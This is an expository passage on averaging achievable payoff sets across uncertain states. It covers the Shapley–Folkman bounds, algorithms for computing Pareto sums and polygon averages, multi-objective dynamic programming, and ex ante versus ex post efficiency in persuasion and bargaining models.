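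Fradelizi and colleagues prove this by counting positive weights. Suppose there are m states. A plan with lotteries puts weights on the vectors in each achievable set. The weights must satisfy d equations to give the right expected vector, and m more to add up to 1 in each state. By a theorem of Carathéodory, if such a system has a non-negative solution, it has one with at most d + m positive weights. Every state needs at least one positive weight, which leaves at most d extra. So at most d states have more than one positive weight, and only those states involve a lottery.

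Starr (2008), in the dictionary entry *Shapley–Folkman theorem*, defines the radius of a set as the radius of the smallest ball that contains it. The lemma implies that if m sets in d dimensions each have radius at most R, every point in the convex hull of their sum is within R√d of the sum (or R√m, if m is smaller than d). The bound R√d does not grow with the number of sets. An average scales each set by its probability, so with m equally likely states, where m is at least d, the bound becomes R√d/m, which shrinks to zero as m grows.

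Starr's refinement replaces the radius with the inner radius, which measures the size of the holes in a set rather than its overall size. The inner radius is the smallest r such that every point in the convex hull is a weighted average of points of the set that all lie in one ball of radius r. It is 0 for a convex set. The whole numbers from 0 to 10 have radius 5 but inner radius 1/2.

With ten equally likely states, each with the achievable set {(0, 2), (2, 0)}, the average consists of the eleven points (0, 2), (0.2, 1.8) and so on to (2, 0). Neighboring points are about 0.28 apart, so the points in the hull furthest from the average are halfway between neighbors, about 0.14 from each. Each state's set has radius √2, or about 0.14 after scaling by 1/10, and multiplying by √2 for the two dimensions gives a bound of 0.2 on this distance. But the sets all lie on one line, so the calculation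 needs only one dimension, and the bound falls to √2/10, or about 0.14, which is exactly the actual distance.

In the running example, the scaled sets ½A₁ and ½A₂ both have radius 0.79, and the bound is 1.12. The actual largest gap is 0.88, which occurs at two points of the parallelogram, (3.625, 4.375) and (4.375, 3.625), each equidistant from its three nearest vectors.

Having many states does not help if one of them has most of the probability. Suppose the achievable set is {(0, 2), (2, 0)} in eleven states, one with probability 0.9 and ten with probability 0.01 each. The average consists of two tight clusters near (0, 2) and (2, 0), and the midpoint (1, 1) is 1.13 away from the nearest vector in the average. A more refined version of the bound reflects this, because it is the square root of the sum of the squares of only the d largest scaled radii.

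Budish and Reny (2020), in *An improved bound for the Shapley–Folkman theorem*, tighten the bound by using half the diameter of the sets instead of the radius, where the diameter is the largest distance between two points of a set. Half the diameter is never more than the radius, and for an equilateral triangle it is about 13% less. In higher dimensions the improvement can approach 30%. For a set of two points, half the diameter equals the radius, so the two bounds are the same in the examples above. No bound of this form can do better in general, because the four corners of a unit square are the sum of two pairs of points with radius 1/2, and the center of the square is √2/2 from every corner, which equals both bounds.

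Budish and Reny apply their result to allocating university courses. With 100 courses and five per student, the older bound allows a single course to be oversubscribed by up to 21 students, and theirs by up to 15. Kerdreux, Colin and d'Aspremont (2017), in *An Approximate Shapley-Folkman Theorem*, use the theorem to bound the error from replacing a non-convex optimization problem with a convex one. They call the standard bound "highly conservative" and relax it in several ways.

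Splitting a state into more equal parts brings the average closer to its hull, but a vector in the average can drop out when the number of parts increases. The vector (1, 1) is in the average of {(0, 2), (2, 0)} over two equal states, but not over three, where the only points between the original two are (2/3, 4/3) and (4/3, 2/3). Fradelizi and colleagues studied whether the gap between the average and the hull can grow as the number of equal parts increases. With one or two criteria, the largest gap never grows. With d criteria, this holds at least when the number of parts exceeds d. The volume missing from the hull can grow when there are 12 or more criteria.

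The finite result can also be used to prove the continuum result. Tardella (1990), in *A New Proof of the Lyapunov Convexity Theorem*, takes a point between the expected vectors of two plans and divides the states into 2d events of equal probability. By the Shapley–Folkman lemma, at most d of these events need a mixture of the plans, and the chooser can follow a single plan on each of the others. Tardella then divides the half that still needs a mixture in the same way, and so on. The part that needs a mixture halves at each step, so its contribution shrinks to zero.

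### Averages over many independent draws

The same effect appears when a decision recurs. Suppose the state is drawn afresh and independently each year, and take the Minkowski average of the achievable sets that come up. In *A strong law of large numbers for random compact sets*, Artstein and Vitale (1975) proved that such averages converge with probability 1 to the expectation of the sets' convex hulls, even if the sets are not convex. In the running example, this limit is the full parallelogram rather than the four vectors.

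A chooser who alternates between a and b in the years when state 1 occurs, and takes b whenever state 2 occurs, will average close to (4.75, 3.75) per year in the long run. That vector appeared earlier when state 1 was split in two, and alternating achieves it without a lottery. Such alternation is a good reason to convexify if the decision recurs and only the long-run average matters, but it does not apply to someone who chooses once.

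Artstein and Vitale first prove the theorem for convex sets, then extend it to nonconvex ones. A convex set's support function gives a single number for each choice of weights, so for any fixed weights the ordinary law of large numbers applies to the yearly support values. Kadets and Zavarzina complete a proof of this kind by showing that it is enough to check a countable collection of weights. The result extends to nonconvex sets of radius at most R because, by Starr's bound, the average over n years is within R√d/n of its convex hull.

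That gap usually shrinks faster than the error due to chance. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* gives a central limit theorem for random sets, under which the distance between the average set and its limit typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Over a hundred years, an unusual run of one state will therefore tend to affect the average more than any holes in the sets.

Some versions of the law require the number of criteria to be finite. Kadets and Zavarzina show that with finitely many criteria, if the yearly sets are independent, convex and uniformly bounded, the average set approaches the average of the yearly expectations, even if the sets follow different distributions. In every infinite-dimensional space, they construct a sequence of convex sets for which this fails. If the sets all have the same distribution, the law also holds in infinite dimensions, and *Convexification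 in Limit Laws of Random Sets in Banach Spaces* (Artstein and Hansen, 1985) shows that compact sets do not need to be convex for it to hold.

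## Computing the average set

The running example has only four plans, so we could list them all. With five options in each of ten states, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 plans, and each additional state multiplies that number by five. Most of these plans aren't needed to find an efficient vector, and practical methods avoid listing them. The best method depends on how the achievable sets are specified.

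| Form of the achievable sets | Method | Cost of combining two states |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of n vectors, no lotteries | Add the lists and delete dominated sums | About n² steps with two criteria, often more with three |
| Convex polygons with n corners | Merge the edges by slope | About n steps |
| Polytopes given by inequalities | Solve linear programs | One small program per state for each list of weights |

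### Finite lists

The algorithm first multiplies each payoff vector in a state's list by that state's probability. It then adds the first two lists by forming every pairwise sum, and deletes the sums that another sum dominates. It adds each remaining state's list to the result in the same way, deleting dominated sums after each addition.

These deletions do not change the efficient vectors of the average. If x′ dominates x, then x′ + y dominates x + y for any vector y the other states contribute, so no efficient vector of the average can use x. The deletions also cannot make a dominated vector look efficient, because in a finite list each deleted vector is dominated by an efficient one, which also dominates everything the deleted vector did.

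Mifrani (2024), in *Efficient points in a sum of sets of alternatives*, traces this rule to Moskowitz, who used it in 1975 in an algorithm for finding efficient statistical decision rules. D. J. White corrected the proof in 1980 and showed that the rule can fail, which can happen when a set is not closed. Let B contain (0, 5) and all the vectors (t, 0) with t at least 1 but below 2. Each (t, 0) is dominated by another with a larger t, so pruning leaves only (0, 5). Adding {(0, 6), (1, 0)} then gives (0, 11) and (1, 5), which both look efficient. But (1, 5) is dominated by (1, 6), the sum of (0, 6) and the vector (1, 0) that was pruned from B.

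The work pruning saves depends on the scores. Suppose the ten states are equally likely and every score is a whole number from 0 to 10. If we add the scores and divide by ten only at the end, the first score of a sum over m states is a whole number from 0 to 10m. With two criteria, two different efficient vectors cannot share a first score, so at most 10m + 1 sums survive. The whole calculation forms at most 2,265 sums instead of 9,765,625 and ends with at most 101 vectors. At the other extreme, if all the vectors in each list have the same total score, no sum dominates any other and pruning removes nothing.

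Pruning also becomes less effective as the number of criteria grows. In *Generator Sets for the Minkowski Sum Problem*, Lyngesen, Gadegaard and Nielsen (2025) added two to five lists of 50 to 300 vectors in 1,280 test problems. The number of efficient sums grew exponentially with the number of criteria, but polynomially with the number of lists and their length. In the largest problems with five lists, it reached tens of thousands with two criteria and tens of millions with five criteria.

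Some vectors are efficient in their own state but never contribute to an efficient sum. With two criteria, Lyngesen and colleagues needed on average 65% of the listed vectors to generate all the efficient sums, compared with 97% with five criteria. Identifying the unneeded vectors early is worthwhile if each vector takes a long calculation to find.

All this applies only to the efficient part of the average. Someone who reads the set as a range of possible outcomes and wants to know the worst ones also has to keep the dominated vectors.

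### Fast methods for Pareto sums

Computer scientists call the efficient part of the Minkowski sum of two lists their Pareto sum. Route planners often need it. If one list holds the time and cost of each good route from A to B, and another does the same for B to C, their Pareto sum describes the good routes from A to C through B. Route planners minimize time and cost, but their methods also work for maximizing payoffs if the signs are reversed.

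*Pareto Sums of Pareto Sets* (Funke, Hespe and colleagues, 2024) compares several methods for two criteria. One of them, "Sort & Compare", goes through the sums in descending order of first score, taking the higher second score first when there is a tie. It keeps a sum only if its second score is higher than that of the last sum it kept. In the running example, the order is (5, 3), (4.5, 4.5), (3.5, 3.5), (3, 5). It keeps the first two, drops (3.5, 3.5) because 3.5 is below 4.5, and keeps (3, 5).

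For each vector in one list, the method stores only the next sum that uses that vector and replaces that sum after processing it, so it never has to store all n² sums at once. The running time is proportional to n² log n.

Another method, successive sweep search, moves from one efficient sum to the next and takes about n steps for each, so it works best when few sums are efficient. For two lists of 100,000 vectors with normally distributed scores, Sort & Compare took 122 seconds on average and the sweep took 1,065. For lists of 60,000 vectors in which almost every sum was efficient, Sort & Compare took 2,500 seconds and the sweep took 142,000. But on a road network with 3.8 million junctions, which required 48.8 million mostly small Pareto sums, the sweep took 9,668 seconds and Sort & Compare took 47,375. Funke and colleagues suggest starting with the sweep and switching to Sort & Compare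 once it has found n efficient sums.

An exact method probably cannot be much faster than n² in general. Funke and colleagues compare the problem with (min,+)-convolution, which takes two lists of n numbers and finds, for each possible total of two positions, the smallest sum of two entries, one from each list, whose positions add up to that total. They convert each number into a vector whose first score is the number's position and whose second score is the number plus a large term that depends on the position. The large term prevents sums with different position totals from dominating each other, so the Pareto sum contains the answer for every total. A method that computed Pareto sums in n^1.9 steps would therefore solve convolution equally fast, which most specialists believe is impossible. The argument holds even if only about 2n of the sums are efficient.

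Gokaj and Künnemann (2025), in *Completeness Theorems for k-SUM and Geometric Friends*, prove a similar bound under the weaker assumption that there is no fast way to tell whether three lists contain three numbers, one from each, that add up to zero. Under the same assumption, Gokaj, Künnemann and colleagues (2025), in *(Multivariate) k-SUM as Barrier to Succinct Computation*, show that finding k efficient sums takes about nk or n² steps, whichever is smaller. A large saving is therefore possible only when k is well below n. They also construct such cases, using lists of any length n, with no dominated vectors, whose Pareto sum has a fixed small size.

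Approximation avoids this barrier. Gokaj, Künnemann and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating Pareto Sum via Bounded Monotone Min-Plus Convolution*, round every score to a grid of width t and keep one original vector for each occupied grid cell. They find the Pareto sum of the rounded vectors and return the corresponding sums of original vectors. For every sum in the full set, the result contains one that is at most 2t worse on each criterion. If the scores range from 0 to W and the permitted error is Δ, the computing time is roughly n + (W/Δ)^1.6. For lists of a million vectors with scores up to two million, allowing an error of 20 cut the computing time by up to three orders of magnitude.

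The errors add up across states. Combining ten states takes nine Pareto sums, so if each sum has an error of at most Δ, the final error is at most 9Δ. An analyst who can tolerate an error of 0.09 in the expected scores can therefore allow up to 0.01 in each sum.

With three or more criteria, comparing each sum with the last one kept is no longer enough, because any earlier sum might dominate it. In *Improved Dominance Filtering for Unions and Minkowski Sums of Pareto Sets*, Karathanasis, Kontogiannis and Zaroliagis (2025) still go through the sums in sorted order, so a later sum never dominates an earlier one and they never have to remove a kept sum. They store the kept sums in a tree with a bound on the scores in each branch, so one comparison with the bound can rule out a whole branch. This made computing Pareto sums up to 4.5 times as fast as the best earlier method on data from New York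 City's roads, and up to 13.2 times as fast on synthetic data. In the worst case, the method still compares every sum with every other, which takes about n⁴ steps.

### Convex polygons

If lotteries are available and there are two criteria, each achievable set is a convex polygon, and the calculation is much easier. Scale each polygon by its state's probability and write its edges as arrows pointing clockwise around it. Sort the arrows from all the polygons by direction. Then lay them end to end, starting from the sum of the polygons' highest corners (the leftmost if there is a tie). They trace the outline of the average set.

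This works because, for any given weights, the best corner of the average set is the sum of the best corners in each state. As the weights shift gradually from the second criterion towards the first, each state's best corner does not change until the weights are perpendicular to one of that state's edges, and then it moves along that edge. The best corner of the average set moves along the same edge at the same time, so the average set's edges appear in order of slope.

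In the running example, each state's set is a segment, which counts as a polygon with one edge out and one edge back. After scaling by 1/2, state 1 contributes the arrow (0.5, −1.5) and state 2 contributes (1.5, −0.5), along with their reverses. The starting point is (1, 3.5) + (2, 1.5) = (3, 5). Adding the flatter arrow first gives (4.5, 4.5), and then adding the steeper one gives (5, 3). Adding the reversed arrows gives (3.5, 3.5) and then (3, 5) again, which completes the parallelogram.

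Each slope is the loss on the second criterion per point gained on the first. Switching from a to b loses a third of a point per point gained in state 2 and three points in state 1, so the switch in state 2 comes first along the frontier. With hundreds of states, an analyst can build the whole frontier by sorting the available switches from the smallest loss per point gained to the largest.

Merging two polygons whose edges are already in order takes time proportional to their total number of edges. Ten polygons with five corners each have 50 edges in total, so their average has at most 50 corners, even though there are 9,765,625 ways to choose one corner from each polygon.

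Funke and colleagues also use this merge on lists without lotteries, as a quick way to find some of the efficient sums. It can miss others even when every vector in each list is a corner of that list's hull, although they state that it finds them all in that case. For example, the sums of {(0, 2), (2, 1)} and {(0, 3), (3, 0)} are (0, 5), (2, 4), (3, 2) and (5, 1). All four are efficient, but the merge misses (3, 2), which lies below the segment from (2, 4) to (5, 1). In the tests by Lyngesen and colleagues, most efficient sums were like this. Even when almost every listed vector was a corner of its list's hull, only 7.6% of the efficient sums on average were corners of the hull of all the sums.

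### Polytopes given by inequalities

Often we know the constraints on the achievable vectors but don't have a list of them. Alice, for example, can divide her terraces between rice and wine in any proportion, as long as the two areas total no more than her land. If her constraints are linear inequalities and her harvest is proportional to the area planted, her achievable set in each kind of weather is a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides.

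Write z(s) for the decisions taken in state s, M(s)z(s) ≤ b(s) for the limits on them, and U(s)z(s) for the resulting payoff vector. Each state gets its own copy of the decision variables, because a plan may choose differently in each state. (Someone who must decide before learning the state gets a single copy, shared by all states.) The average set is

{ Σ p(s)U(s)z(s) : M(s)z(s) ≤ b(s) in every state s }.

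This description is short even when the set has a very large number of corners. We find the support value for weights w by maximizing the weighted total of the expected vector subject to the limits. This is a linear program, which standard software can solve with many thousands of variables.

The program also splits into one small program per state. The objective is the sum of the terms p(s) × w·U(s)z(s). Each term involves the decisions of only one state, and no constraint connects two states, so maximizing each term separately maximizes the total. A test for efficiency by Arieli and colleagues is based on the same idea.

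A requirement on the expected scores connects the states. Suppose someone in the running example can use lotteries and wants the highest expected first score subject to an expected second score of at least 4. The answer is (4⅔, 4), reached by taking b in state 2 and taking b with probability 1/3 in state 1. Solving each state's program separately could not produce this answer, because the requirement does not specify how much each state should contribute. The joint program contains all the copies of the variables, so it can include the requirement as one more inequality.

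Csirmaz (2018), in *Inner approximation algorithm for solving linear multiobjective optimization problems*, addresses how to find all the non-dominated vectors of a linear multiobjective program and the decisions that produce them. With two criteria, a simple method is to find the best vector for each criterion alone, choose weights that give these two vectors the same weighted total, and solve the program for those weights. If this gives a vector with a higher total, that vector is a new corner, and the search continues on either side of it. Otherwise, the segment between the two vectors is part of the frontier.

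In the running example, maximizing each criterion alone gives (5, 3) and (3, 5). These points have equal totals under the weights (1, 1), and solving the program with those weights gives a third corner, (4.5, 4.5). Solving it with the weights (3, 1) and (1, 3) then confirms the two remaining segments. Finding a frontier with k corners this way takes 2k − 1 programs, which is five here.

When a weight is zero, a dominated vector can tie with the one that dominates it. If (5, 3) and (5, 1) are both achievable, for example, both score 5 under the weights (1, 0), and the software may return (5, 1). *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2026) notes that only strictly positive weights guarantee an efficient answer. Breaking ties by maximizing the other criterion solves the problem.

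The number of corners rises steeply with the number of criteria. Suppose each of m states offers a segment between two vectors. In each state, the weights for which the two ends tie form a line through the origin if there are two criteria, and a plane if there are three. These lines or planes divide the possible weights, including negative ones, into regions, and each region corresponds to one corner of the average. With d criteria, the largest possible number of regions is

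2 × [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, d−1)],

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n. Ten states can therefore produce 20 corners with two criteria, 92 with three and 260 with four. For a hundred states, the figures are 200, 9,902 and 323,600. With more than three or four criteria, it is usually better to compute support values for the weights people care about than to look for every corner.

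Some achievable sets are unions of several polytopes, as when a factory can either shut down or run at between 50% and 100% of capacity. *Inner Approximation of Minkowski Sums* (2018), which concerns the combined flexibility of many energy devices, uses the fact that Minkowski sums distribute over unions, so the sum of A ∪ B and C is the union of A + C and B + C. Ten states with two pieces each have 1,024 combinations of pieces, but for given weights it is enough to solve one program for each piece, keep the better result in each state, and average those results.

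### Several stages of uncertainty

Uncertainty often resolves in steps, as when a farmer first hears a seasonal forecast and later sees the weather. Group the states by what the first step reveals, and write P(C) for the probability of group C. Averaging within each group and then across the groups gives the ordinary average set:

Σ_C P(C) Σ_{s in C} [p(s)/P(C)] F(s) = Σ_s p(s)F(s).

This holds because c(A + B) = cA + cB for any two sets, convex or not, so P(C) cancels. The inner sum is the conditional expectation of the set given the group. *The Aumann Integral and the Conditional Expectation of a Set-Valued Random Variable* (Li, Ogura and Kreinovich, 2002) treats such expectations on general measure spaces.

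Suppose the forecast names the true state with probability 3/4, but the chooser sees the state before acting and can use lotteries. After a forecast of state 1, the average set is ¾A₁ + ¼A₂, with efficient corners (2.5, 6), (3.25, 5.75) and (4, 3.5). After a forecast of state 2, the efficient corners are (3.5, 4), (5.75, 3.25) and (6, 2.5). Averaging the two sets with weight 1/2 each gives back the efficient corners (3, 5), (4.5, 4.5) and (5, 3).

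Now suppose the chooser takes an early action that gives one state or the other probability 3/4, instead of hearing a forecast. The two sets are the same, but the chooser decides which one applies, so we take their union instead of their average. Without lotteries, the union has eight vectors, six of them efficient: (2.5, 6), (3.25, 5.75), (3.5, 4), (4, 3.5), (5.75, 3.25) and (6, 2.5). If the chooser can also use a lottery to pick the early action, (3.5, 4) and (4, 3.5) are no longer efficient, because an even mixture of (3.25, 5.75) and (5.75, 3.25) gives (4.5, 4.5).

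A multi-objective Markov decision process repeats this pattern over many stages. At each stage, the chooser is in some position x, takes an action a, receives a payoff vector r(x, a), and moves to a new position y with probability P(y | x, a). (The literature calls positions "states".) Let V_t(x) be the set of expected total payoff vectors available from position x at stage t. After the last stage this set contains only the zero vector, and the earlier sets follow by working backward:

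V_t(x) = ∪_a [ r(x, a) + Σ_y P(y | x, a) V_{t+1}(y) ].

The sum is a Minkowski sum over the next positions, and the union is over the actions. White published a recursion of this kind in 1982 for processes that never end and discount later payoffs. Barrett and Narayanan's convex hull value iteration (2008) keeps only the corners of the convex hull at each step, which is enough if lotteries are available or if the chooser will rank payoff vectors by a weighted sum.

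Without pruning, the number of plans quickly becomes unmanageable. If every position offers two actions and each action has two possible next positions, there are 2 plans with one stage to go, 8 with two, 128 with three, 32,768 with four and more than two billion with five. With pruning at every stage, each action requires a Pareto sum of two much shorter lists, with the complexity given above.

Rounding shortens the lists further but makes the scores less accurate. Suppose each stage adds an error of at most e to every score, and a payoff one stage later counts for a fraction g of the same payoff now. The total error is then at most e + ge + g²e + …, which equals e/(1 − g). For g = 0.95, this bound is 20e.

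To achieve a vector from the final set, the chooser needs a record of how it was computed. The record contains the first action and, for each position that might follow, the later vector used in the sum. On reaching a position, the chooser aims for that later vector and looks up its record in turn. A chooser who instead picked any efficient vector available at each position could end up with a dominated plan.

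For a single list of weights, the recursion reduces to ordinary dynamic programming with one number for each position, so none of this is necessary. This is because the support value of a union is the highest of the separate support values, and the support value of an average is the average of those values.

### Checking the result

Checking support values catches many mistakes. For any choice of weights, the average of the best weighted totals in each state must equal the highest weighted total in the computed set. For weights (2, 1) in the running example, the best totals are 11 in state 1 and 16 in state 2. Their average is 13.5, which matches the weighted total of (4.5, 4.5). If the calculation kept dominated vectors, negative weights also test the lower side of the set. For weights (−1, −1), the best total is −7 in both states, which matches the weighted total of (3.5, 3.5).

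This check can miss errors in a finite list, because only corners determine support values. In tests by Lyngesen and colleagues, corners made up on average 4.5% of the efficient sums. A useful additional check is to draw a few hundred plans at random and compute their expected vectors directly. Each vector must either appear in the pruned list or be dominated by a vector in it.

Counting corners is another quick test. With two criteria, the average of several polygons has exactly one corner for each different edge direction among them. Lyngesen and colleagues prove that, with any number of criteria, the average has at least as many efficient corners as any single state's set. This rule does not hold for efficient vectors in general, so a pruned list shorter than one of the original lists may still be correct.

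Finally, inputs with known answers can help check the program. If every achievable set contains a single vector, the program must return the ordinary expected vector. If only one state offers a choice, the average must be a scaled and shifted copy of that state's set. In the running example, reducing state 2's set to the single vector (4, 3) should give (3, 5) and (3.5, 3.5), which is ½A₁ shifted by (2, 1.5). Pruning doesn't change this result, since neither vector dominates the other.

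## Picking a point before or after the state is known

An average set usually has many efficient vectors, so someone has to choose among them. They can pick a vector from the average set before learning the state, then follow the plan that achieves it. Or they can wait until they know the state and pick from that state's achievable set. The two methods use the same sets and probabilities but can lead to different expected payoffs.

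Economists call a judgment *ex ante* if it comes before the uncertainty resolves and *ex post* if it comes after. Mongin and Pivato (2018) apply the distinction to the Pareto principle, by which society should respect unanimous preferences. The principle has two versions, because people can agree about uncertain prospects or about final outcomes. For plans, the two versions are:

- A plan is efficient ex ante if its expected vector is efficient in the average set.
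- A plan is efficient ex post if its vector in each state is efficient in that state's achievable set.

A plan that is efficient ex ante is also efficient ex post, for the same reason that pruning a state's dominated vectors removes no efficient plans. But a plan can be efficient ex post without being efficient ex ante. In the running example, all four plans are efficient ex post, but taking b in state 1 and a in state 2, which averages to (3.5, 3.5), is not efficient ex ante.

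### One list of weights for every state

Arieli and colleagues explain why a plan can be efficient in every state yet inefficient ex ante. Suppose there are finitely many states and options, and the chooser can use lotteries. A plan is then efficient ex ante exactly when there is a single list of positive weights for which its choice in every state has the highest weighted total achievable there. Every vector that is efficient in its own state has the highest weighted total for some positive weights, but those weights may differ from state to state.

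With two criteria, only the ratio w₁/w₂ matters. In state 1, (3, 4) scores at least as high as (2, 7) when 3w₁ + 4w₂ ≥ 2w₁ + 7w₂, which means the ratio is at least 3. In state 2, (4, 3) scores at least as high as (7, 2) only if the ratio is at most 1/3, so no ratio meets both conditions.

| Plan | Ratio needed in state 1 | Ratio needed in state 2 | Ratios that work in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| a in both states | at most 3 | at most 1/3 | at most 1/3 |
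| a in state 1, b in state 2 | at most 3 | at least 1/3 | 1/3 to 3 |
| b in state 1, a in state 2 | at least 3 | at most 1/3 | none |
| b in both states | at least 3 | at least 1/3 | at least 3 |

A plan that passes the test is efficient. If the plan has the highest weighted total in every state, its expected vector has the highest weighted total in the average set, by the averaging property of support functions. Any vector that dominated it would have a higher weighted total, because all the weights are positive, so no vector in the set dominates it.

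For the converse, suppose a plan is efficient ex ante. A *deviation* is the change from the plan's vector in some state to the vector of another option in that state. The chooser can use lotteries to make small amounts of several deviations at once. Making a deviation d in state s with a small probability e/p(s) changes the expected vector by e·d. Since the plan is efficient, no combination of deviations with nonnegative coefficients can raise one criterion without lowering another. Otherwise, a small amount of that combination would improve on the plan.

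Arieli and colleagues then use a theorem of Mangasarian about finite lists of vectors. Either some non-negative combination of the vectors is an improvement of this kind, or there are strictly positive weights under which no vector in the list has a positive weighted total. No combination of deviations is an improvement, so such weights exist. Under them, the plan's choice in every state gives the highest weighted total, because no deviation raises it.

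In the failing plan, the deviations (−1, 3) in state 1 and (3, −1) in state 2 add up to (2, 2), a gain on both criteria. Arieli and colleagues show that with two criteria, checking deviations one at a time and in pairs is enough. The weights act as an exchange rate between the criteria, and a plan wastes payoff if, in one state, it gives up more of one criterion for a point of the other than it would have to give up in another state. The condition does not include the probabilities, so the same plans pass whatever positive probabilities the states have.

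Without lotteries, passing the test still guarantees efficiency, but an efficient plan can fail it. With a single state, for example, (4, 4) is efficient in {(0, 10), (4, 4), (10, 0)} but fails the test. With a continuum of states, an efficient plan still has common weights in almost every state, but some of the weights may be zero because the average set can then have a curved frontier. The highest point of a disc, for example, is efficient, but it is best only when the horizontal criterion has zero weight.

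### How much an efficient plan can randomize

The test also limits the use of lotteries. Arieli and colleagues prove that, for all possible payoffs except a set of volume zero, a plan is efficient only if the number of actions it uses with positive probability in each state, summed over all states, is less than the number of players plus the number of states.

The proof works by counting equations. If a plan randomizes over m actions in some state, all m must tie for the highest weighted total, which puts m − 1 equations on the weights. Summed over states, this gives as many equations as the total number of actions used minus the number of states. There are k weights, but only their proportions matter, and k − 1 independent equations fix those proportions. One more equation would generically leave no solution except weights that are all zero. The total number of actions used can therefore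 exceed the number of states by at most k − 1.

With two players, this allows a lottery between two actions in one state and in no other. In the running example, tossing a fair coin between a and b in both states uses four actions, one more than allowed. The actions tie in state 1 only at a weight ratio of 3 and in state 2 only at 1/3, so no single ratio makes both coin tosses optimal. The tosses average to (4, 4), which (4.5, 4.5) dominates. If the plan takes b in state 2, a lottery in state 1 alone is undominated, because its expected vector lies on the frontier between (4.5, 4.5) and (5, 3).

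The exceptions are rare among all possible payoffs but not in practice. If the achievable set is {(0, 2), (2, 0)} in both states, the two points tie under equal weights in each state, so every lottery over them is efficient. The same happens whenever two people divide a fixed sum in every state and each values money at a constant rate.

For a continuum of states with no atoms, Arieli and colleagues prove the stronger result that an efficient plan generically uses a single action in almost every state. The same weights must apply in every state, and for fixed weights, two actions tie only if the state satisfies a certain equation. Generically, the probability that it does is zero. Lyapunov's theorem already implies that lotteries are unnecessary in such models, and this result adds that a plan using them in a set of states with positive probability is generically inefficient.

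This creates a problem for rules that use lotteries to make people reveal private information. Arieli and colleagues discuss a rule that Miralles derived in 2012 for allocating two indivisible objects without payments. If two agents want different objects, each gets the one they prefer. If they want the same object, each starts with a 1/2 probability of getting it, and they bid for the other object in units of that probability. Under Miralles's assumptions, this rule maximizes the agents' total expected payoff among all rules that give them no reason to lie. The rule is inefficient ex ante, even though every allocation it might produce is efficient ex post.

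In a simplified case, suppose both agents want the same object, one values it at 0.9 and the other at 0.6, and each is equally likely to be the one with the higher value. A fair coin flip gives each agent an expected payoff of 0.375, while always giving the object to the agent who values it more gives each 0.45. But under that rule, agents who only had to state their values would exaggerate them, so getting honest reports means accepting the lower payoffs of the coin flip.

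### When one player controls the information

Communication can also lead players to an inefficient plan. In Bayesian persuasion, a sender commits in advance to a rule for sending messages about the state, and a receiver reads the message and chooses an action. Arieli and colleagues give an example with five actions and two states, here called low and high. Each entry lists the sender's payoff, then the receiver's.

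| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 | Action 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low state | (2, 9) | (10, 8) | (0, 6.4) | (3, 4) | (1, 0) |
| High state | (2, 0) | (10, 4) | (0, 6.4) | (3, 8) | (1, 9) |

The sender always wants action 2. The receiver prefers it only when the probability of the high state is between 0.2 and 0.4. If the prior is in this range, the sender reveals nothing, the receiver takes action 2, and the sender gets 10. This outcome is efficient because any change would lower the sender's payoff.

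Now suppose the prior probability of the high state is 0.1. The sender's best rule is to recommend action 2 always in the high state and 4/9 of the time in the low state. This recommendation raises the receiver's probability for the high state to 0.2, which is just enough for the receiver to follow it. Without the recommendation, the receiver learns that the state is low and takes action 1. The expected payoffs are 6 for the sender and 8.1 for the receiver.

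Each choice here is efficient in its own state. But randomizing between actions 1 and 2 in the low state is optimal only if the receiver's weight is eight times the sender's, and with those weights the best action in the high state is 5. Both players would do better with action 5 in the high state and, in the low state, action 2 with probability 2/3 and action 1 with probability 1/3. That plan gives the sender 6.7 and the receiver 8.4. They cannot reach it through persuasion, because a recommendation of action 2 would then reveal the low state, and the receiver would take action 1. Arieli and colleagues compare outcomes with all feasible plans, including those the players would not follow voluntarily.

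With a prior of 0.7, the outcome is not even efficient ex post. In the high state, the receiver sometimes takes action 2 and sometimes action 5. A lottery between these two that gives the sender 3 on average gives the receiver about 7.89, while action 4 gives the sender 3 and the receiver 8. Among priors strictly between 0 and 1, the persuasion outcome is efficient only from 0.2 to 0.4. The prior does not appear in the common-weights test, but it matters here because it determines which actions the players use.

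Arieli and colleagues find the same problem in a model of a seller who has at least two products and prefers any sale to none. The buyer purchases a product only when confident enough that it is the best choice. For a region of priors, the seller's best rule generically randomizes more than an efficient plan can. This also happens for any given prior if the buyer requires a high enough level of confidence.

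If the sender cannot commit to a rule, the model becomes "cheap talk", and an equilibrium is generically efficient only if it involves no randomization. A player randomizes in equilibrium only when indifferent between two actions. The other player usually isn't indifferent, so shifting probability towards the action they prefer would help them without hurting the first player. If the sender's payoff does not depend on the state, then under mild assumptions the outcome is efficient only when the receiver is certain to take the sender's favorite action, so if talk changes what the receiver does, the outcome is inefficient.

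### Average then choose, or choose then average

Suppose the first score is Alice's payoff and the second is Bob's, and they have to agree on a vector. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets out the standard model, which John Nash introduced in 1950. A bargaining problem consists of a convex set of payoff vectors and a disagreement point, which lists the payoffs if the talks fail. Either person can force the disagreement point, but both must agree to any other vector. A bargaining rule picks one vector from every such problem, as a prediction or as a recommendation to an arbitrator.

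In the running example, suppose Alice and Bob can use lotteries and throw payoff away (free disposal), and their disagreement point is (0, 0). They can agree early, by applying a rule to the average set, or late, by applying it to the achievable set of whichever state occurs. The example is symmetric, so their expected payoffs are always equal.

| Rule | Vector it picks | Expected payoff each, early | Expected payoff each, late |
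|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | Highest total | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Nash | Highest product of gains over the disagreement point | 4.5 | 4.33 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Highest gains in proportion to the most each person could get | 4.5 | 4.06 |
| Egalitarian | Highest equal gains | 4.5 | 3 |

The sum rule picks (2, 7) in state 1 and (7, 2) in state 2, which average to (4.5, 4.5). In state 1, the Nash rule maximizes (2 + q)(7 − 3q), where q is the probability of taking option b. The maximum is at q = 1/6, which gives about (2.17, 6.5). State 2 is the mirror image, so the average is about (4.33, 4.33).

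The common-weights test explains the loss. The Nash choice always has the highest weighted total when each person's weight is inversely proportional to their gain. In state 1, Alice gains a third as much as Bob, so her weight is three times his, and in state 2 the weights are reversed. The rule helps whoever is doing badly in the state that occurs, so it trades Alice's gains against Bob's at different rates in different states. It also randomizes in both states and so uses four actions, while an efficient plan can generically use only three.

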